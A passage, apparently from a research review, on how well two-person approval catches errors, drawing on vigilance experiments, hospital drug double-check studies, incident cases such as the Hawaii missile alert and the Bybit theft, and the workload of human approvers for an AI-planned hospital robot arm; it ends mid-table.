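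Detection also depended on the error in other simulations, though these did not compare one checker with two. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, an exercise with planted mistakes in giving opioids, only 60% of participants noticed that the patient's wristband did not match the electronic record. They identified expired medication in 63% of cases. Nearly half of the groups overlooked a recorded opioid allergy, so having several people present did not ensure that anyone noticed.

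Some participants noticed the allergy but gave the drug anyway, because the patient had tolerated it before or because they doubted the record. Similarly, a nurse approving a request may see that the tray's code is wrong, assume the scanner is at fault and approve it anyway. A second approver would help only by disagreeing with that explanation, and two nurses who have both seen the scanner fail many times would probably agree on it.

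*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether double checks of drugs lead to fewer errors than single checks. Most of the comparisons in that review did not define independent checking or examine how closely staff followed it. Some may therefore have compared one nurse with two nurses who were effectively doing a single check together.

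### Why the results differ

The experiments Cymek took part in are similar enough to compare. The table shows whether people did less when they shared a task and whether pairs still outperformed individuals.

| Task and conditions | Did people slacken? | Did pairs do better than one person? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring a plant together, no individual feedback (2016, 2018) | Yes | Not clearly |
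| Monitoring a plant together, individual feedback expected (2018) | No | Yes |
| Checking chemicals in turn, answers hidden (2022) | No | Yes |
| Checking chemicals in turn, answers visible (2022) | The second person did | Yes |
| Searching images in turn, answers hidden (2024) | No | Yes |
| Searching images in turn, answers visible (2024) | Not clearly | Yes |

Whether checkers work independently explains part of the pattern. In the 2022 study, people slackened when they saw a reliable partner's answers but not when the answers were hidden. Hiding answers is not enough, though, because the plant operators in 2016 loafed even though they could not see what their partners had found.

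Individual feedback also only partly explains whether people loaf. It removed loafing among the plant operators, but the image searchers in the experiment with hidden answers worked hard even though Cymek had told them that only the team's result would count.

Another likely reason is how easily people could skip a check. In the plant, a diagnosis disappeared after five seconds if nobody opened the readings, so people could leave it to their partner by doing nothing. The image searchers had to go through every image themselves. Under a two-approver rule, neither approver can ignore a request, because the arm will not move until both answer, but pressing "approve" takes hardly more effort than doing nothing. The rule would be closer to the image search if each approver had to enter something they could know only by looking, such as the last three digits on the tray's label.

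The image search also left much more room for a second person to help, because people working alone found only 40% of the hidden letters but checked 78% of the plant's diagnoses. A small study could therefore detect the benefit more easily in the image search. The results are closer in proportion, since pairs left 40% fewer diagnoses unchecked in 2016 and missed about half as many letters in 2024. These percentages do not apply to approvers who each miss one unsafe request in ten, because the possible benefit depends on how well each person does alone.

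The findings on accountability may be compatible too. Feedback brought people who shared a task back to the level of people working alone, but there is no sign that it raised anyone higher. Pilots probably already feel responsible for their aircraft, so telling them they are accountable may add little. In the hospital, individual feedback can therefore keep the first approver from putting in less effort because there is a second, but it is unlikely to help either of them recognize a convincing but false message from the planner.

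### An experiment on robot approvals

These experiments suggest that the test proposed earlier, with a disabled robot arm and planted faults, should compare at least four groups: one approver with the usual time, one approver with twice the time, two approvers who can't see each other's answers, and two approvers of whom the second sees the first one's decision. Half of each group would expect individual feedback. Everyone would have another job to do during the test, because nurses and operators do.

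The faults should include a wrong label, a drip line outside the camera's view, an uncovered blade and a force limit that is too high. Researchers would need to report results for each fault separately, because an average could hide that a second approver catches every wrong label but no dangerous force limits. They should also pause the test after some requests and ask the approvers what was on the tray. This would show whether an approver who missed a fault didn't look, looked without noticing it, or noticed it and approved the request anyway.

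Such an experiment needs many requests because faults are rare. Suppose one approver misses 10% of unsafe requests and a pair misses 2.3%, the figure for moderate dependence. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 150 faults in each group. If one request in 100 has a fault, each group has to review 15,000 requests. At 20 seconds per request, this would take 40 approvers, or 40 pairs, about two hours each. Researchers would actually need more faults than this, because several faults reviewed by the same person provide less information than the same number reviewed by different people. They would need about ten times as many to distinguish moderately dependent pairs from independent ones, which would miss 1%.

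Planting faults more often would save researchers time, but it would probably make the approvers look better than they are, because people miss more targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). Cymek put targets in 10% of the images, whereas breast screening finds only three to five cancers per 1,000 cases. Unsafe robot requests could be rarer still. As a compromise, researchers could run most of the experiment with one fault in 100 requests and a smaller part with one in ten, to measure how much the approvers' performance depends on the fault rate.

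## Observation of hospitals: what happens to double checks in daily work

Nobody has run that experiment with a robot arm, but hospitals have asked two people to approve risky physical actions for decades. Before a nurse gives a high-risk drug, a second nurse often has to confirm it. Giving a drug, like handing a tray across a bed, is a physical act close to a person, and an injection can't be undone. In *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals*, 97% of the hospitals that answered required a double check for injected chemotherapy, 85% for intravenous drugs and 83% for children's doses.

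Hospitals offer the largest body of field evidence on two-person approval. Nurses give drugs all day, and each dose has a written order, so researchers can compare what the patient received with what the doctor prescribed.

### Independent and primed checks

Suppose a doctor prescribes 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram for a child who weighs 12 kilograms, and the vial contains 50 milligrams per millilitre. The correct dose is 180 milligrams, or 3.6 millilitres. The first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kilograms and draws up 6.3 millilitres.

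In an independent check, the second nurse works out the volume from the order and the child's chart, without hearing her colleague's answer. She gets 3.6 millilitres and only then looks at the syringe, where the mistake is obvious. In a primed check, the first nurse holds up the syringe and says that it contains 315 milligrams, which is 6.3 millilitres. The second nurse correctly divides 315 by 50, gets 6.3 and agrees, but the 315 was her colleague's mistake.

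A second nurse who hears nothing from the first may still not be fully independent. She usually knows whose work she is checking and may trust an experienced colleague, as Koyama and colleagues point out in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a review of hospital studies.

### Comparing one nurse with two

In 1992, Kruse and colleagues published an early comparison of single and double checking in three wards of an Australian geriatric unit. One ward switched from double to single checking, another switched the other way, and the third double-checked throughout. Over 46 weeks the nurses gave 129,234 doses of lower-risk drugs, which patients swallowed, inhaled or had applied to the skin. There were 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with single checking and 2.12 with double checking.

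The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to about one fewer error per 1,160 doses. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018) report in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* that Kruse's team questioned whether such a small effect mattered to patients. If 1% to 4% of drug errors cause harm, the range Koyama and colleagues cite, nurses would have to double-check about 29,000 to 116,000 doses to prevent one injury.

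However, the researchers probably missed most of the errors, because they relied on charts and voluntary incident reports. Other studies have found errors in 20% to 25% of doses. If double checking also prevented 29% of the unrecorded errors, it would have stopped one for every 14 to 17 doses, a much higher rate than the recorded errors suggest, but the study can't show whether it did. Error rates also fell on all three wards during the study, perhaps because the nurses knew that someone was counting errors.

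Koyama and colleagues searched for studies published up to October 2018, found 13, and rated only three as good. One of these measured only how often nurses followed the rule. Another was the simulation by Douglass and colleagues, in which independent checks caught more planted errors than primed checks did. The third covered 1,058 doses at a Finnish hospital. Nurses double-checked 81% of them, and the odds of an error were 56% lower for the double-checked doses. Koyama and colleagues list these checks as independent, but a later team says the study did not define them, so it is unclear what the nurses did.

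Some of the weaker studies had flaws that favoured double checking. In a trial with 5,238 insulin injections, nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched medical records for errors in the single-check group. Double checking appeared to lower the odds of an error by 28%. Once the researchers allowed for the same nurse giving many injections, the reduction shrank to 15% and was no longer statistically significant.

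No study in the review measured harm to patients, and the review concluded only that the evidence is insufficient. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration*, a later review, cites it as showing that double checking, as nurses carry it out, is not effective. That claim is too strong, because most of the studies were too small or too poorly designed to detect a moderate benefit.

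### Watching nurses in Sydney

Westbrook and colleagues (2021) avoided several of these problems by watching nurses at work. Trained observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers recorded each dose and how the nurses checked it, but could not see the patients' drug charts. A reviewer then compared the doses with the charts, without knowing which doses two nurses had checked.

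The hospital required an independent double check for most drugs. Under its policy, nurses were not to share details of the drug before or during the check, and a flow chart showed each nurse's role. Of the 3,563 doses that needed a check, nurses checked 36 (1%) independently. They gave 92.5% a primed check and 6.5% an incomplete check or none.

| Hospital rule | What the nurses did | Doses | Errors per 100 doses |
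| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double check required | Double-checked | 3,332 | 72 |
| Double check required | Did not complete a double check | 231 | 71 |
| Double check optional | Double-checked | 416 | 29 |
| Double check optional | Did not complete a double check | 1,161 | 37 |

The error rates are high because Westbrook and colleagues counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except wrong timing. They also could count several errors in one dose. They rated most errors as minor.

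Where the hospital required a double check, doing one made no detectable difference to how many errors reached patients or how serious they were. The comparison is not very precise, because nurses skipped or cut short the required check for only 231 doses. About 42% of those doses contained at least one error. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the results are consistent with double checking changing that rate to anywhere between about 32% and about 47%.

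Even the most favourable figure would mean the second nurse prevented only about a quarter of the faulty doses. An independent checker who missed one error in ten would have prevented 90%. Part of the gap may come from errors that a second nurse had little chance of catching, such as an infusion that her colleague set to the wrong rate after the check. Still, the result looks much more like the high or complete dependence in the earlier calculations than like two independent checks.

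The study therefore shows that primed checks, at least as nurses in this hospital did them, give weak protection. It provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because 36 doses are too few to analyse separately.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Hospitals require double checks for the drugs that are easiest to get wrong, so double-checked doses can contain more errors even if checking helps. The type of drug confounds the comparison because it affects both the checking and the errors. If all the Sydney doses are combined regardless of the hospital's rule, those that two nurses checked had 67 errors per 100 and the others had 42. Double checking then seems harmful, although it made almost no difference for one group of drugs and was associated with fewer errors for the other.

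Confounding can also make double checking look more effective than it is. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports on 452 prescriptions in a Brazilian hospital. Nurses missed at least one dose on 4% of the prescriptions they had double-checked and on 14% of the others. The rate was about 70% lower with double checking, although the researchers describe the reduction as 30%. But they counted a dose as missed if nobody had recorded giving it, and a prescription as double-checked if a nurse had stamped it. A nurse who is careful about stamping is probably also careful about recording doses, so the difference may partly reflect better record-keeping. The researchers did not adjust this comparison for how ill the patients were or how busy the unit was.

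Observers can distort the results too. Westbrook and colleagues note that nurses may have followed the rule more closely and worked more carefully because somebody was watching. Observers spent weeks on the wards beforehand so that staff would get used to them, which probably reduced the effect. If some of the effect remained, independent checks are rarer than the observed 1% when nobody is watching.

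### Why nurses skip checks

Most studies in Koyama and colleagues' review found that nurses carried out between 52% and 97% of required checks. These figures may not show which parts of a check nurses skip. In a British children's hospital, nurses followed the rule at least 90% of the time for 11 of 15 steps, but only 30% of the time did they independently calculate the dose, the step most likely to reveal a misread weight. Robot approvers might similarly confirm the tray's code every time but seldom trace the planned path.

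*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of why nurses skip checks and what hospitals have done about it. In a survey of 48 British children's nurses, 85% named interruptions as an obstacle, 83% named staff shortages and heavy workloads, and 65% said a second nurse was not always available. Crowded drug rooms made it harder to prepare and check doses without being disturbed.

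Nurses also decide for themselves whether a check is worth doing. They were more likely to ask for one when a drug seemed dangerous or a calculation was hard, and less likely when they knew the drug or patient well. This uses a colleague's time sensibly, but it fails when the nurse is confident and wrong. The nurse who misread 12 kilograms as 21 would have no reason to ask for a check.

Junior nurses sometimes hesitated to ask senior colleagues for a check because they feared annoying them or seeming to question their skill. A robot's gate could send the request automatically, so junior nurses would not have to ask. They would still find it just as hard to refuse a request that a surgeon had already approved.

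Distance from colleagues also mattered. In a small Australian study, newly qualified nurses double-checked 97% of the relevant drugs in the drug room, where colleagues were already present, but only 80% at the bedside. The bedside check is the last chance to notice that the drug is about to reach the wrong patient.

### Attempts to improve adherence

Zhao and colleagues found only four studies of remedies.

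| Setting | What the hospital introduced | Adherence before | Adherence after | How researchers measured it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insulin on two US rehabilitation units | Stickers for the second nurse to sign, posters, training | 35% | 72% | Signed records |
| Infusion pumps in a US children's imaging service | A check within the existing pause before a procedure, reminders, regular feedback | 0% | 90% | Staff reports |
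| Dose calculations in a Malaysian neonatal unit | Retraining and a written procedure | 79% | 5% | Covert observation |
| High-risk drugs in a large Chinese hospital | A standard independent check, barcodes, audits | Not reported | 100% | Inspections and nursing records |

The Malaysian result is the worst, and the only one from researchers who watched nurses without their knowledge. The researchers attributed the fall mainly to a lack of available colleagues and a reluctance to interrupt busy ones. Training cannot help much if nobody is free to do the check. But the researchers observed for only two weeks in each of two years, so staffing may have changed for other reasons.

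The other figures are hard to interpret because they mostly count signatures or staff reports. A signed sticker doesn't show whether the second nurse did her own calculation. Measured by signatures, the Sydney nurses would have scored over 90%, even though almost none of their checks were independent.

The imaging service is the best model. Its staff already paused together before each procedure, so nobody had to go and find a colleague for the check. The second person caught four pump programming errors before they affected a patient, and over 90% of cases started without delay. A hospital could similarly ask for both approvals of planned robot movements in an operating theatre during the pause before surgery, but this would not work when a nurse suddenly needs a tray.

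### What nurses believe

Schwappach and colleagues surveyed 389 oncology nurses in three Swiss hospitals, and 274 replied. Of these, 94% were convinced of the benefits of double checking as their own unit practised it, and 92% thought that the extra safety justified the resources.

Many of the same nurses saw weaknesses in the double check. 28% agreed that it was often a superficial routine, 33% often felt distracted when a colleague called them to one, and 45% said that two people sometimes made the same mistake. Nurses were more confident in themselves than in others. While 15% said that they sometimes relied too much on the second person, 30% said this of some colleagues. Many of them could have been thinking of the same careless colleague, but 95% also believed that they noticed when they were inattentive. The circuit-board inspectors in the earlier experiment also thought they were trying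 hard, but they still missed defects.

The survey is good evidence that nurses value double checks, but not that the checks work, because people remember the errors they catch and rarely find out about the ones they miss. Almost all of the nurses found it reassuring that a colleague would check dangerous drugs they had prepared. That reassurance could be valuable even if the checks prevented few errors, but it could also encourage the social loafing seen in the laboratory.

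Nurses' beliefs about double checking can change with experience. Schwappach and colleagues describe a hospital where nurses strongly opposed a switch to single checking. A year and a half later, they welcomed the change and said it made them feel more accountable. A hospital that introduces two-person approval for a robot should therefore expect staff to defend the rule whether or not it works, and should measure missed faults instead of asking whether people feel safer.

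### The case for checking fewer drugs

The Sydney hospital required double checks for 69% of the doses in the study, and each check took the second nurse more than six minutes on average. A check that nurses do so often easily becomes routine. Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving double checks for higher-risk situations and giving wards enough staff to do them properly. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US safety organisation, agreed with Koyama and colleagues that good studies were scarce, but defended independent checks if hospitals use them judiciously.

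A nurse who has to do three double checks in a shift can plausibly give each one more attention than a nurse who has to do thirty, but the direct evidence for this is weak. In Sydney, when double-checking was optional, the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower for doses that nurses chose to double-check than for doses they didn't. Nurses may make better use of a check when they have asked for it because something seems uncertain. But they also chose to double-check more often when they were not multitasking, and a nurse with time to spare makes fewer mistakes anyway. Westbrook and colleagues adjusted for multitasking, but they could not adjust for everything that makes a shift calm.

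A rule that requires double checks only for a short list of dangerous drugs would also miss this benefit, which came from lower-risk drugs, mostly ones that children take by mouth. The benefit was mainly a reduction in minor errors. Before adjustment, 7.5% of the doses that nurses chose to double-check had an error with moderate or serious potential for harm, compared with 6.6% of the others.

A recent survey seems to be evidence against selective checking. In *Medical error in neonatal units* (Massenzi, Parladori and colleagues, 2026), 89 Italian units reported how they checked drugs and how many errors they had each year. Units where a second nurse checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had about six times the odds of reporting five or more errors, compared with units that checked all drugs.

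This probably reflects differences in reporting more than differences in safety. Units that checked only high-risk drugs also had about four times the odds of units that did no such checks, and it seems unlikely that checking the most dangerous drugs could be that much worse than checking none. Units with electronic or anonymous reporting systems also reported more errors, most likely because they recorded more of what went wrong. The survey is therefore poor evidence for or against a selective rule.

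For some errors, software may be a better second checker than a person. Koyama and colleagues describe a study of 12 rural US hospitals in which 9 of 10 errors reached the patient where nurses double-checked, 16 of 23 where one nurse checked, and 4 of 12 where nurses scanned barcodes. These numbers are far too small to settle the matter, but a scanner, unlike a nurse, cannot be influenced by a confident colleague. For the hospital arm, it makes sense to have software compare the tray's code with the procedure and to reserve the second approver for checks that software does poorly.

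A hospital could combine both forms of selective checking for its robots. It would require two approvers for a short list of requests, such as carrying an uncovered blade over a patient, and let a single approver call in a second for any other request that looked doubtful. A thief with one stolen key would not call in a second approver, so the list would have to include every action that the hospital wants to protect against deliberate misuse.

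### From syringes to robot arms

The low adherence to double checks in hospitals doesn't carry over directly to robots, because an approval gate can enforce some things that a hospital policy cannot. A nurse holding a syringe can give the drug without a second check, but the robot's arm cannot move until both approvers answer. The gate can also hide the first answer until the second approver has entered their own.

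Its causes do carry over. If the second approver is busy, a nurse who needs the tray can't skip the check, so she may pressure the colleague to approve without looking, or borrow a badge. The log would then show perfect adherence. Two approvers in the same room can also talk, and a remark such as "it's just the blue tray again" primes the other person no matter how well the software hides their answers.

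The AI planner's summary can also prime both approvers. If they read "blue tray, clear path" before they look, they are in the same position as the nurse who divided 315 by 50.

Nurses checking a drug can also compare the syringe with a written order, while many robot requests have no similar reference. An approver can compare a tray's label with the list for the procedure, so the hospital evidence applies fairly well to wrong trays and wrong patients. But no chart states how close a moving tray may safely come to a drip line, so two approvers may disagree more often about that distance, or both may accept whatever the planner proposes.

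The biggest difference is that a nurse at the bedside can see and do more than a remote operator. The nurse can turn the vial to read the label, ask the patient's name and stop halfway through an injection. The operator down the corridor sees only what the camera and the planner put on the screen, and has to decide before the arm moves. The operator may be interrupted less often, which should help with checking codes and planned paths. But for anything outside the camera's view, a remote second approver will probably add even less than the second nurse did in Sydney, who had the drug in front of her.

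## Case reports: approvals that failed and single-person errors

Hospital studies can measure how often double checks fail, but they rarely show how a particular error got past two people. Official inquiries and court cases can, because investigators reconstruct what each person saw and believed. This section covers a false missile alert that one person sent alone, a bank payment and a cryptocurrency transfer each approved by three people, and a death involving a factory robot that could move without anyone's approval.

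### The Hawaii missile alert

On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. An officer at the state's emergency management agency had sent a live alert during a drill, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.

Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, described the sequence of events for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. The night supervisor decided to run an unannounced drill at the 8 a.m. shift change and mentioned it to the day supervisor. The day supervisor thought it was only for the night shift and so was not there to supervise. At 8:05 the night supervisor phoned the day officers, pretending to be the US military's Pacific command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contained a sentence from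 the script for a real attack, "this is not a drill".

Three officers heard the recording on a speakerphone. The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not the word "exercise". He chose the live alert from a menu that listed live and test alerts together. The software displayed "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and he clicked yes. His colleagues found out when his phone sounded the alarm.

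The officer who sent Hawaii's false missile alert did not need anyone else's approval. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a Senate committee that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert, because only this officer thought the attack was real. This inference is stronger than most claims about what would have prevented an accident, since his colleagues had heard the same recording at the same moment and understood it correctly.

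Whether a second officer would have caught the error depends on what that officer would have seen. The prompt had the same wording for tests and live alerts, and it did not show the message again. A colleague who expected a test could have read the prompt and clicked yes as well. In the state's internal inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, Oliveira (2018) recommended that the prompt name the action, such as a real-world missile alert, and that the software require a supervisor's password.

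Investigators were at first unsure whether the officer had believed the attack was real or had picked the wrong menu item, and he refused to speak to the FCC. The FCC accepted in its final report that he had believed it was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. A clearer prompt would probably catch a menu slip, but an officer who thinks a missile is coming will confirm a live alert, so he needs somebody else to correct him. That person would have had to act quickly, since the checklist at the officer's agency put the alert among the steps for the first five minutes.

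Hara (2018) found in *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* that some shifts already required two people to send a missile alert but others did not, and that the software had no feature to enforce the rule. On the day of the mistaken alert, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) announced a two-person rule for both tests and real alerts. Including tests makes sense because an officer who sends a live alert by mistake may think it is a test.

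Seeking approval also slowed the correction, because staff wrongly believed that they had to consult the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) before issuing it. In Oliveira's timeline, they called at 8:26 without getting through and reached FEMA at 8:30. Wiley says that everyone on the call then agreed within 45 seconds. Those four minutes were a small part of the delay, most of which came from having no procedure for a false alert.

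Stopping further transmission of the alert had been quicker because one person could do it. When the officer who had sent it did not respond, a colleague took over his mouse and cancelled the alert.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020, Citibank was supposed to pay $7.8 million in interest to lenders of its client Revlon, a cosmetics company. The bank instead sent them almost $900 million, because it also repaid loans that were mostly not due for another three years.

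The payment was part of a restructuring of the loans. The bank's software, Flexcube, could handle it only if staff entered the transaction as though Revlon were repaying the loans in full. Flexcube would then calculate the interest for each lender, and staff would divert the principal, the borrowed money, to an internal Citibank account. Staff had to change three settings to divert it, but they changed only the one labelled "principal".

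Citibank required three people to agree on the payment. One contractor entered it, a second checked it, and a senior Citibank manager gave final approval. The trial court found that all three believed the "principal" setting was enough to send the principal to an internal account, contrary to the software's instructions. The email asking the manager for approval said that the principal was going to that account, and he agreed that it was.

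This was a primed check, like that of a nurse who correctly divides the wrong number her colleague gave her. The manager confirmed that the setting matched the plan, but the plan rested on a misunderstanding he shared. The second and third approvals added nothing because the approvers had all learned the same wrong rule.

Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning did not give the amount, and the staff expected $7.8 million to leave. If the screen had shown the total, any of the three would have had a good chance of noticing the error, because the total was more than 100 times too large. Software could also have compared the total with the interest due and blocked the payment, even if nobody understood the settings.

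The same mistake is possible at the bedside. Suppose a setting called "hold" keeps the gripper closed during the movement, but a second setting determines whether it stays closed after a protective stop. If both approvers think "hold" covers both cases, each can look carefully, see it switched on and approve. A screen that displayed the consequence, "gripper opens if the arm stops", would be safer.

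Approval by several people can also make others less suspicious. The trial judge let the lenders keep about $500 million partly because they had good reason to think a bank like Citibank would not make such a mistake. Similarly, a nurse receiving a tray might skip checking the label herself because two colleagues have approved it.

The ruling did not stand (Dickinson Law, *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly*, 2022), and the bank settled with all ten lenders in December 2022 (Law360, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*, 2020). Citibank had more than two years to undo its error, but a hospital cannot undo the error once a robot arm has dropped a hot tray.

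### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole over 400,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether and a related token, worth about $1.5 billion, from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. Bybit (2025) said the theft happened during a scheduled transfer between two of its own accounts. The Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, says chief executive Ben Zhou and two other executives all had to sign the transfer.

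The signers used a web page from Safe, which supplied the account software, and signed on a separate device. The page showed the transfer they expected, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the account. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Zhou explained that every signer saw the same false page and that he signed last, without first checking the transaction on his device. About half an hour later, the finance chief phoned to tell him the money was gone.

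The approval rule failed at Bybit because it depended on the signers seeing what they were signing, and their screens showed something else. The earlier quorum calculations counted how many approvers a thief would have to compromise, but these thieves did not need to compromise any. Action binding did not help either, because the signatures correctly covered one exact transaction, and that transaction was the thieves'. A fourth executive would probably have signed too after reading the same page.

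The separate device offered a second source of information, but it might not have saved them, because signing devices often show a transaction as code that few people can interpret. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) said that making transactions easier to verify is a challenge for the whole industry. A hospital that gives its approvers a second display should therefore test whether they can spot a wrong tray or path on it in the few seconds they have.

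In a later press release, Bybit (2025) said outside investigators had found no sign of a break-in on its own network, and the thieves had got in through a developer at Safe. Both companies had reason to limit their share of the blame, but the foundation's statement also traces the attack to a Safe developer's computer. Checking Bybit's network would therefore not have revealed the problem. The theft bears out Schrock's warning about the company that runs the approval service.

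### Deaths at factory robots

No published investigation appears to cover a robot injury in which two people had approved the movement. The closest evidence comes from accidents in which the robot moved without anyone's approval, which are useful for examining what an approver could have known.

*Working with robots* (Etherton and Collins, 1990) describes two deaths that the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) investigated. In the later case, a robot moved starter motor housings between conveyors and three milling machines. A fence surrounded the robot, but only half of the folding gate had an interlock, a switch that stops the robot when someone opens the gate. The fence also had two unguarded openings.

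On 11 October 1986, an operator entered a robot's work area while the robot was running automatically. He had nine years' experience with it, and nobody knows why he went in. The arm made a normal programmed move, struck him in the chest and knocked him onto a conveyor, where it kept pressing down on him. Co-workers found him and raised the arm, but he died.

Two approvers at a console would have had no reason to refuse such a routine movement unless they had looked into the cell just before the arm moved and seen a man standing in its path.

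In the other death, in 1984, a robot pinned an operator against a steel pole. The man at the next machine could not see the spot from his workstation, so as a second approver there he would have had to approve without checking it. He went to look only because he had heard an air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes.

In the 1986 case, the same robot had struck the man on the head ten months before his death, when he entered while it was running. The company then added the folding gate and told him again to stop the robot before entering. An approver who knew this history might have checked the cell more carefully, but closing the openings would have protected him whether or not anyone was paying attention. After his death, the company closed them and programmed the robot to cut its own power if a movement took too long.

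Other investigations describe movements that the victims set off. Claims Journal (2019) reports that in December 2015 a worker reached under the forks of a driverless forklift to remove plastic that was blocking its sensors. He had not cut the power, and when he removed the plastic, the forks came down on him. In 1999, according to NIOSH, an operator's foot tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform descended and killed him. Requiring approval for every restart could have helped in either case, but only if the approver had looked under the forks or platform.

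An approver may also look in the wrong place. Michigan State University's *Case 404* describes a technician who died while troubleshooting a line on which robots passed parts between neighbouring cells. IBTimes UK's *'Rogue robot' blamed for crushing human colleague to death at Michigan factory* covers a lawsuit over what appears to be the same death. The lawsuit alleges that a robot from another section entered the one where she was working. Somebody watching only the robot's own section would have seen nobody in danger. For the hospital arm, the approver needs to see both the trolley where the tray starts and the bed where it will arrive.

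A second person could have helped in a few of these accidents. In another death that Michigan State University investigated, co-workers knew that the robot had trouble when its sensors failed to detect a part. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* includes an injury from a demolition robot after someone accidentally bumped its remote control. Requiring a second approval would have blocked that command, but so would an enabling switch, which needs only one person.

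Colleagues were often more useful after the accident than before it. In the 1984 case, they tried several times to free the trapped man with the robot's hand-held controller and failed. They freed him with a controller from another robot about 30 minutes after he became trapped. In a third Michigan case, Michigan State University found that the victim was the only person on the shift who knew the code for moving the robot away. A hospital that restricts who may start its robot arm should make sure everyone at the bedside knows how to free a trapped hand.

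Etherton and Collins suggest posting a qualified person at the control panel during brief maintenance to prevent anyone from starting the robot. But they warn that two people can confuse each other. This happened in Hawaii, where the supervisors had different ideas of who was taking part in the drill.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Who approved | Cause | Did a second or third approver help? |
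| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawaii alert | One officer | Single error | There was none; one probably would have, with a clear prompt |
| Citibank payment | Three people | Common cause: a shared misunderstanding | No |
| Bybit theft | Three executives | Compromise of a shared display | No |
| 1986 robot death | Nobody | Missing information | There was none; one would have needed to see into the cell |

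In the Hawaii case, the information that would have prevented the mistake was already available in the room. In the other three cases, an extra approver would have needed information that the people involved lacked or did not use: the total payment, a readable version of the real transaction, or a view of the man inside the fence. A hospital can test its own plans by naming a particular fault and asking how the second approver would find out about it.

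### Why published cases cannot give a failure rate

The table's two approval systems, at Citibank and Bybit, became famous because they failed. When a checker notices a wrong account number and a colleague corrects it, there is no court case. These two failures therefore don't show that three-person approval is useless.

Some near misses become known later. Civil Beat's *Hawaii fires man who sent out false missile alert top administrator resigns* (2018) reports that the officer had confused drills with real emergencies at least twice before, in a fire test and a tsunami test. No alert reached the public then, and the earlier confusion became public only because of the inquiry into the false missile alert. It is not clear whether a colleague stopped him or he was not able to send an alert.

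The earlier calculations show that a collection of failures can be misleading. Two approvers who each miss 10% of unsafe requests, with moderate dependence between their errors, stop 977 out of 1,000 unsafe requests and allow 23. If investigators study only those 23, their reports will all describe two people approving something dangerous and will leave out the 977 requests that were stopped.

The 23 also give a distorted picture of the causes. About 14 come from whatever the approvers share, and about 9 from two unrelated lapses. If a is the level of dependence and p is each approver's miss rate, the share of joint failures with a common cause is:

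a / (a + (1 − a) × p)

With a = 1/7, this is about 60% when each approver misses one unsafe request in ten, and 94% when each misses one in 100. The more careful the approvers are, the more their remaining failures will look like Citibank's or Bybit's. These two cases are good evidence that common causes can make three people fail together, but we would expect to read about such cases even if three-person approval usually worked very well.

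Severe failures are also overrepresented in published reports, because a death or the loss of a billion dollars is more likely to prompt an inquiry than a dropped tray. Investigators know the outcome, so a warning seems more obvious to them than it did to the people who overlooked it.

Records of robot accidents also contain little detail. Claims Journal quotes a complaint that injury data systems lack detailed information on how robot incidents happen. OSHA's search results summarise each accident in one line, and the results for "robot" include an employee who died of natural causes.

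A hospital could collect some of the missing evidence by having the gate record every request that one approver allowed and the other refused. Somebody would have to review these disagreements, because some would be false refusals. The record would still omit unsafe requests that both approvers allowed but that hurt nobody, so the hospital would need to plant faults to estimate how common these are.

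## Workload and delay: what two approvals cost and how alert fatigue sets in

The main running cost of a two-approver rule is the approvers' time, which they spend on planted faults as well as real requests. A hospital that sends too many requests pays more in wages, and its approvers catch fewer of the dangerous ones because they are approving all day.

### Staffing the approvals

Suppose a hospital runs 20 robots that each send 12 requests an hour, and each of the two approvers takes 30 seconds to review a request:

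20 × 12 × 2 × 30 seconds = 14,400 seconds

If two-person approval takes four hours of review for every hour of operation, four people have to review without a pause. If software decides nine in ten requests and sends only the rest to approvers, review time falls to 24 minutes per hour of operation.

Two people could split that work, spending 12 minutes each, but each would still get 24 requests an hour. One request every two and a half minutes is a lot for a nurse who is also looking after patients.

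The four-hour total depends heavily on the 30 seconds allowed for each approval. At Plus One Robotics, remote supervisors who help warehouse robot arms usually take about six seconds per request, according to Robotics 24/7. At that speed, the hospital's 240 requests would take 48 minutes. But these supervisors only choose the next parcel when a robot can't, and don't have to judge whether a movement could hurt somebody.

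*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for a task closer to the hospital's. Eighty volunteers approved or refused actions proposed by an AI office agent, such as emailing a file to an auditor. Each of the four groups of 20 saw a different amount of evidence.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Acceptable requests refused | Median time |
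| --- | --- | --- | --- |
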